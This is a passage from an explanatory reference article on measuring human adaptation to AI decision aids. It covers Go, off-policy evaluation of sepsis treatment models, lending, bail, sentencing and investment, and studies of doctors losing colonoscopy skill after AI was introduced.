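This is consistent with the evidence of better decisions after 2016, because tension describes a style of play and is largely unrelated to who is winning. Decision-quality scores going back to 1950 show no comparable rise before AlphaGo. Professionals may have started playing more complicated games on their own and only later, with the engines' help, learned to play them well.

It does show how simply comparing averages can mislead. Anyone who compared tension before and after 2016 would have credited AlphaGo with the whole difference, including the part that had built up since 2008. Shin and colleagues' first dataset began in 2014, too late to reveal that earlier trend. The military comparison gives some protection against this error, because a trend that affected all players equally would cancel out. The longer record from 1950 gives more.

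## Using adaptation measures in medicine, law and finance

Shin and colleagues proposed the Human-AI Gap for any field in which AI decides better but people make the final decision and answer for it. They suggested using it to track how doctors prescribe, how managers run companies and how teachers choose what to teach next. The measure suits Go unusually well because both players want to win, the game record shows everything a player could see on the board, and the program that scores the moves can beat any human. A hospital, by contrast, has to decide what counts as a good result, its records omit much of what a doctor notices, and it may not have an AI whose valuations are as trustworthy.

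### Learning what a treatment is worth

Go programs learned their value functions by playing millions of games against themselves. Researchers can't experiment on patients that way, so they use records of past treatment. They divide each hospital stay into steps, such as hours. For each step, they need the patient's state (blood pressure, test results and so on), the doctor's action and the state that followed. They also choose rewards, for example −20 points if the patient dies.

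Software then estimates Q, the value of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = average of [reward + γ × highest Q in the next state].

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The software uses a form of reinforcement learning that starts with guesses for the values of Q and recalculates them from the records until they stop changing. A doctor's gap is the highest Q available in the patient's state minus the Q of the action she took.

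The software can compare two actions only if doctors have taken each one with similar patients. If every doctor gave a drug at a certain blood pressure, the records contain no evidence of how patients at that pressure do when doctors wait.

### Judging a rule that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have done under a treatment rule that their doctors were not following. A common method, importance sampling, uses patients whose treatment happened to match the rule and weights more heavily those whose treatment was unusual for their condition.

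Suppose the new rule is to give everyone a certain drug, and the records cover 100 patients:

| | Patients | Got the drug | Survived after getting it | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder illness | 60 | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Severe illness | 40 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

One in four of the milder patients got the drug, so each of them stands for four. The estimated survival rate under the new rule is

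(12 × 4 + 10 × 2) / (15 × 4 + 20 × 2) = 68%.

A plain average of the 35 treated patients would give 63%, because doctors gave the drug more often to people who were severely ill.

When treatment has many steps, few patients are left to learn from. If a doctor's choice each hour has an 80% chance of agreeing with the rule, only about 47 patients in 10,000 will have had a full day of treatment that agrees with it (0.8²⁴). The estimate can therefore be very uncertain even when the database is enormous.

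### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues applied these methods to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, their software, the AI Clinician, chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). By the software's own estimates, its choices were better on average than the doctors'. Patients died least often when the doses their doctors gave happened to match the software's choices.

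That pattern does not prove that the doses saved anyone, because patients who respond well to ordinary treatment may be more likely both to receive the recommended dose and to survive. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019 that such software may lack information that influenced the doctors' decisions, and that even in a large database, very few patients may have received treatment that matched the rule it learned. Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it made clinical sense.

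### When to start vasopressin

A later study examined a narrower treatment decision for septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually start with the drug norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide each hour whether to add vasopressin. They used records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then tested the model's rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

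Doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of the test patients, while the model recommended it for 87%. The model also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 when doctors started it. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the model's recommendations.

If a hospital used this model to calculate gaps, most doctors would seem to be making a serious mistake, but the size of that mistake would depend on the model's rewards. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, so many small gains could outweigh a death. With the study's discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a death 100 hours away counts for only 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 7 points, which eight prompt reductions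 in norepinephrine would cancel out. The paper suggests repeating the analysis with rewards that prevent such reductions from outweighing a death.

Kalimouttou and colleagues tried giving every part of the reward equal weight and, in a separate test, using two-hour steps. In both cases, the link between following the rule and survival was no longer statistically significant. A doctor's gap could therefore grow or shrink because of technical choices that have nothing to do with her.

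The comparison with simpler rules was also weak. One rule the model beat added vasopressin only after norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which few specialists would defend. Current guidelines suggest adding it at about 0.25 to 0.50, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* cites the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah, who does not think the study shows that the software decides when to start vasopressin better than doctors do. A randomised trial could provide better evidence. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes one that assigns hospitals to add vasopressin when a patient's vasopressor dose reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms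 of norepinephrine. If more patients survive with the lower threshold, there will be much more reason to trust a model that recommends starting early.

### How a good doctor can look wrong

Suppose 200 patients with septic shock have identical records. At the bedside, a doctor can see that half of them have cold, mottled skin and are getting worse. A drug would help those patients but slightly harm the others:

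| | Patients | Would survive with the drug | Would survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting worse | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Stable | 100 | 75 | 80 |

The doctor gives the drug to exactly the right 100 people, and 130 of the 200 survive. In the records, the survival rate is 50% for treated patients and 80% for untreated patients. An AI that learned from these records would conclude that the drug kills people. It would give the doctor a gap of 30 percentage points for each patient she treated, and an average gap of 15 points across all 200, although she made the best choice every time.

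Off-policy evaluation would not reveal the mistake. It would use the survival rate of the 100 patients who went without the drug to estimate survival under the AI's rule of never giving it. The estimate would be 80%, but only 60% of patients would survive under that rule.

Hidden differences can also make a model look better than it is. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of each infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, and Murray and colleagues add that timely antibiotics matter. A team that gives antibiotics promptly may also start vasopressin early, and its patients may survive because of the antibiotics. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain their whole result if it was linked to both following the rule and survival by a ratio of about 1.46, which is fairly modest for something as important as antibiotics.

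### Missing outcomes in bail and lending

A bank has a clearer goal than a hospital but, because of selective labels, never learns what would have happened to the applicants it refused. Suppose its loan officers refuse 100 people whose files look good but who could not explain on the phone what the money was for. The AI has no record of the calls. It has learned from approved applicants with similar files, of whom 5% defaulted. If the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on a default, the AI values each of these loans at

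0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $5,000 = $700.

In fact, 25% of these people would have defaulted, and the bank would have lost an average of $500 per loan. The gap therefore counts each refusal as a $700 mistake, even though refusing saved the bank $500 on average.

Suppose the officers adapt to the AI by approving such applicants. Their gap on these loans falls from $700 to zero, which looks like progress, but the bank's profit falls by $500 per loan. The bank could detect this loss by approving a small random sample of the people its officers would refuse.

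A court could hardly release a random sample of defendants whom judges consider dangerous. It can compare strict judges with lenient ones, as researchers did in New York, but this provides little evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail. The court also has to decide how bad jailing a defendant is compared with a missed court date. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court. If jailing him is one-tenth as bad as a missed court date, a judge who releases him has a gap of 0.1. If jailing him is three-tenths as bad, releasing him is the better choice and her gap is zero.

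### Sentencing has no agreed value function

Bail law at least limits which outcomes a judge may consider. At sentencing, she may have to punish the offender in proportion to his guilt, deter others, protect the public and give him a chance to reform, often without instruction on how much each aim counts.

A 19-year-old burglar gets one year in prison. An AI trained to prevent reoffending might recommend three years, because young people reoffend more often. Another, trained to match the sentence to his blame, might recommend six months. If judges began giving such defendants two years, the gap between their sentences and the first AI's recommendation would shrink, while the gap with the second's would grow. More data would not establish which gap was the right measure of improvement.

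A court can still measure whether judges treat similar cases alike, or whether they apply a rule correctly when it allows only one answer. Both measures are useful, but a court should not present either as a measure of how far a sentence is from the ideal one.

### Separating luck from quality in investment

A fund manager and her clients can usually agree on a goal, such as the highest return after costs for a given level of risk. Share prices also reveal what would have happened if she had bought something else. The main problem is luck. Suppose she is good enough to beat the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, but luck typically moves her result by 6 points in either direction. Her average lead would take

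(2 × 6 / 2)² = 36 years

to reach twice its standard error, which is the usual standard for ruling out chance.

The Human-AI Gap could help because it scores a decision before anyone knows the result. A Go program can rate a move as good even if the player goes on to lose the game. Similarly, an AI could estimate the expected return of the manager's trade and of the trade it would have made, and a later crash would not change either estimate.

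But the AI's estimates also have to be right, and investors can check them only against the same noisy prices. If the AI's preferred trades beat the managers' by an average of half a percentage point, while luck moves a typical comparison by 10 points, an investment firm would need about 1,600 independent comparisons to detect the difference. A firm with many managers might collect that many within a year or two, but one interest-rate decision can move hundreds of shares at once, so the comparisons would not be independent.

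The firm should store the AI's estimates on the day of each trade. If the firm scores old trades with a newer model, that model's training data may include what happened to the shares. Even with good records, a shrinking gap could mean that the managers had improved, or that so many investors were copying the AI's best trades that those trades no longer made money.

### The objection that the gap rewards conformity

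The most serious objection to the gap is that it measures people's choices against the AI's own judgment, which would still be true with a complete record and an agreed goal. The AI's preferred choice always gets a gap of zero, so anyone who departs from it normally gets a positive gap, whether she has made a mistake or corrected one of the AI's.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. One doctor accepts every recommendation, so she has a gap of zero and is right 90 times. Her colleague overrides 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and is right 98 times, but has a larger gap. If the hospital paid bonuses for small gaps, it would pay the better doctor less, and that doctor might eventually stop correcting the AI.

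This objection has less force in Go, where the AI is far stronger than any player and both see the same board. In Shin and colleagues' formal description, the person and the AI face the same state and differ in how they evaluate it and what they then choose. In a hospital, the doctor may also know things the AI doesn't, because she has seen the patient. If she knows that he has stopped taking his tablets and the AI does not, they are no longer evaluating the same state.

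#### Checking the AI's valuations

The best way to check the AI's valuations is to look at what happens to people. If the valuations are good, patients should do worse on average when their doctors' choices have large gaps. Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey of chess research similarly classifies agreement with an engine separately from the result of the game. A hospital could start with the overrides that have the largest gaps and compare the patients' results with the AI's predictions. Hidden differences can distort this comparison too, so randomised trials are better evidence where researchers can run them.

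A panel of independent specialists can check individual cases without waiting for outcomes. The specialists would need all the information the doctor had, but should not be told which choice was hers and which was the AI's. They would probably recognise a broken-leg case, where the doctor knew a decisive fact that the AI lacked. However, panels are expensive, and specialists have conventions of their own. A panel of Go professionals in early 2016 might have marked some of AlphaGo's best moves as mistakes.

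A hospital could also score the same decisions with several models, trained on different records and with different reasonable rewards. If the gap falls with all of them, the doctors have probably done more than learn one model's habits. If it falls only with the model they use at work, they may have learned its mistakes as well. Using several models doesn't solve the problem of hidden information, because they can all lack the same fact.

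### A test with the AI and without it

Even a gap that passes these checks does not show whether people have become more capable or just have better software. The following test is meant to distinguish the two. It is this reference's own synthesis, not an established method.

Before introducing an AI, a hospital measures its doctors' average gap. Later, it measures the gap again in two groups of cases: those where doctors can use the AI and a random sample where they record a decision before they see its advice. It scores every decision with the same version of the AI. Suppose the gap was 6 at the start:

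| Later gap with the AI | Later gap without it | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Reliance: doctors decide better only while they have the AI |
| 2 | 4 | Learning: half of the improvement remains without it |
| 2 | 8 | Deskilling: doctors have become worse at deciding alone |

Doctors who use the AI improve by 4 points in every row, so a hospital that measured only their ordinary work could not tell the three cases apart.

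A hospital that skipped the first measurement could make a worse mistake and conclude that the AI helped most where it had damaged the doctors' skills most. The hospital would see only the difference between the two later gaps, which is 4 points under reliance, 2 under learning and 6 under deskilling.

The hospital also needs enough cases and a comparison group, such as similar doctors who have not yet received the AI, because new training or a change in patients could alter the gap. If the gap varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 8 points, comparing 1,000 decisions made before the AI with 100 unaided ones made afterwards would give a margin of error of about 1.6 points, which is barely small enough to detect a change of 2 points.

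A smaller gap when doctors work without the AI does not prove that they have learned, because they could have memorised the AI's mistakes along with its good answers. Doctors may also concentrate harder when they know the hospital is testing them, or pay less attention because they expect the AI to correct them. Patient outcomes can help distinguish learning from memorised mistakes, and making unaided work a regular part of the job may help reduce these changes in attention.

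### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

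*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The same doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
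|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This resembles the deskilling row of the test, but the detection rate is based on real findings rather than an AI's valuations, so the conformity objection does not apply.

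A study that began after the AI arrived would have compared only the last two rows and credited the AI with an improvement of about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in earlier randomised trials, because the doctors working without AI may already have been performing below their old standard. The idea is important, but these data support it only weakly. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the first and last rows after adjusting for the patients and doctors.

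#### Reasons for doubt

The study had no comparison group without AI, so something else may explain the fall in the detection rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything the extra patients might have changed, such as how rushed or tired the doctors were.

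The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates. Unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, because they are partly luck. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination as before, although the numbers were too small to rule out a decline.

Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may have kept the skill but paid less attention on days without the AI because they had grown used to its prompts. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused.

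Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, offer another explanation. When a tool reliably does one part of a job, people practise that part less and focus more on others, such as exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. In a reply, three researchers from the Polish study describe it as hypothesis-generating and call for trials.

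#### Later studies in Japan and Norway

Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients examined from 2021 to 2023, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced seemed to improve in the rooms without it. But doctors might have improved over the three years anyway, which could hide some deskilling.

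In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
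|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate also seemed to stay higher afterwards, but almost all of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Those who had found the most polyps from the start did most of the later examinations. The pattern for the less experienced doctors is therefore closest to reliance. The experienced doctors' detection rate barely changed at any stage.

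The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Experts might look less carefully while they are used to prompts, then recover once they know that none are coming. The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill, since its results for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall of about 5 percentage points. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, reasonably calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

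#### Whether the lost skill matters

Some skills stop being useful. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

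The same could happen with colonoscopy if AI becomes reliable enough that nobody needs to find polyps without it. Until then, a hospital that expects its doctors to notice polyps the AI misses depends on the skill that declined in the Polish study.
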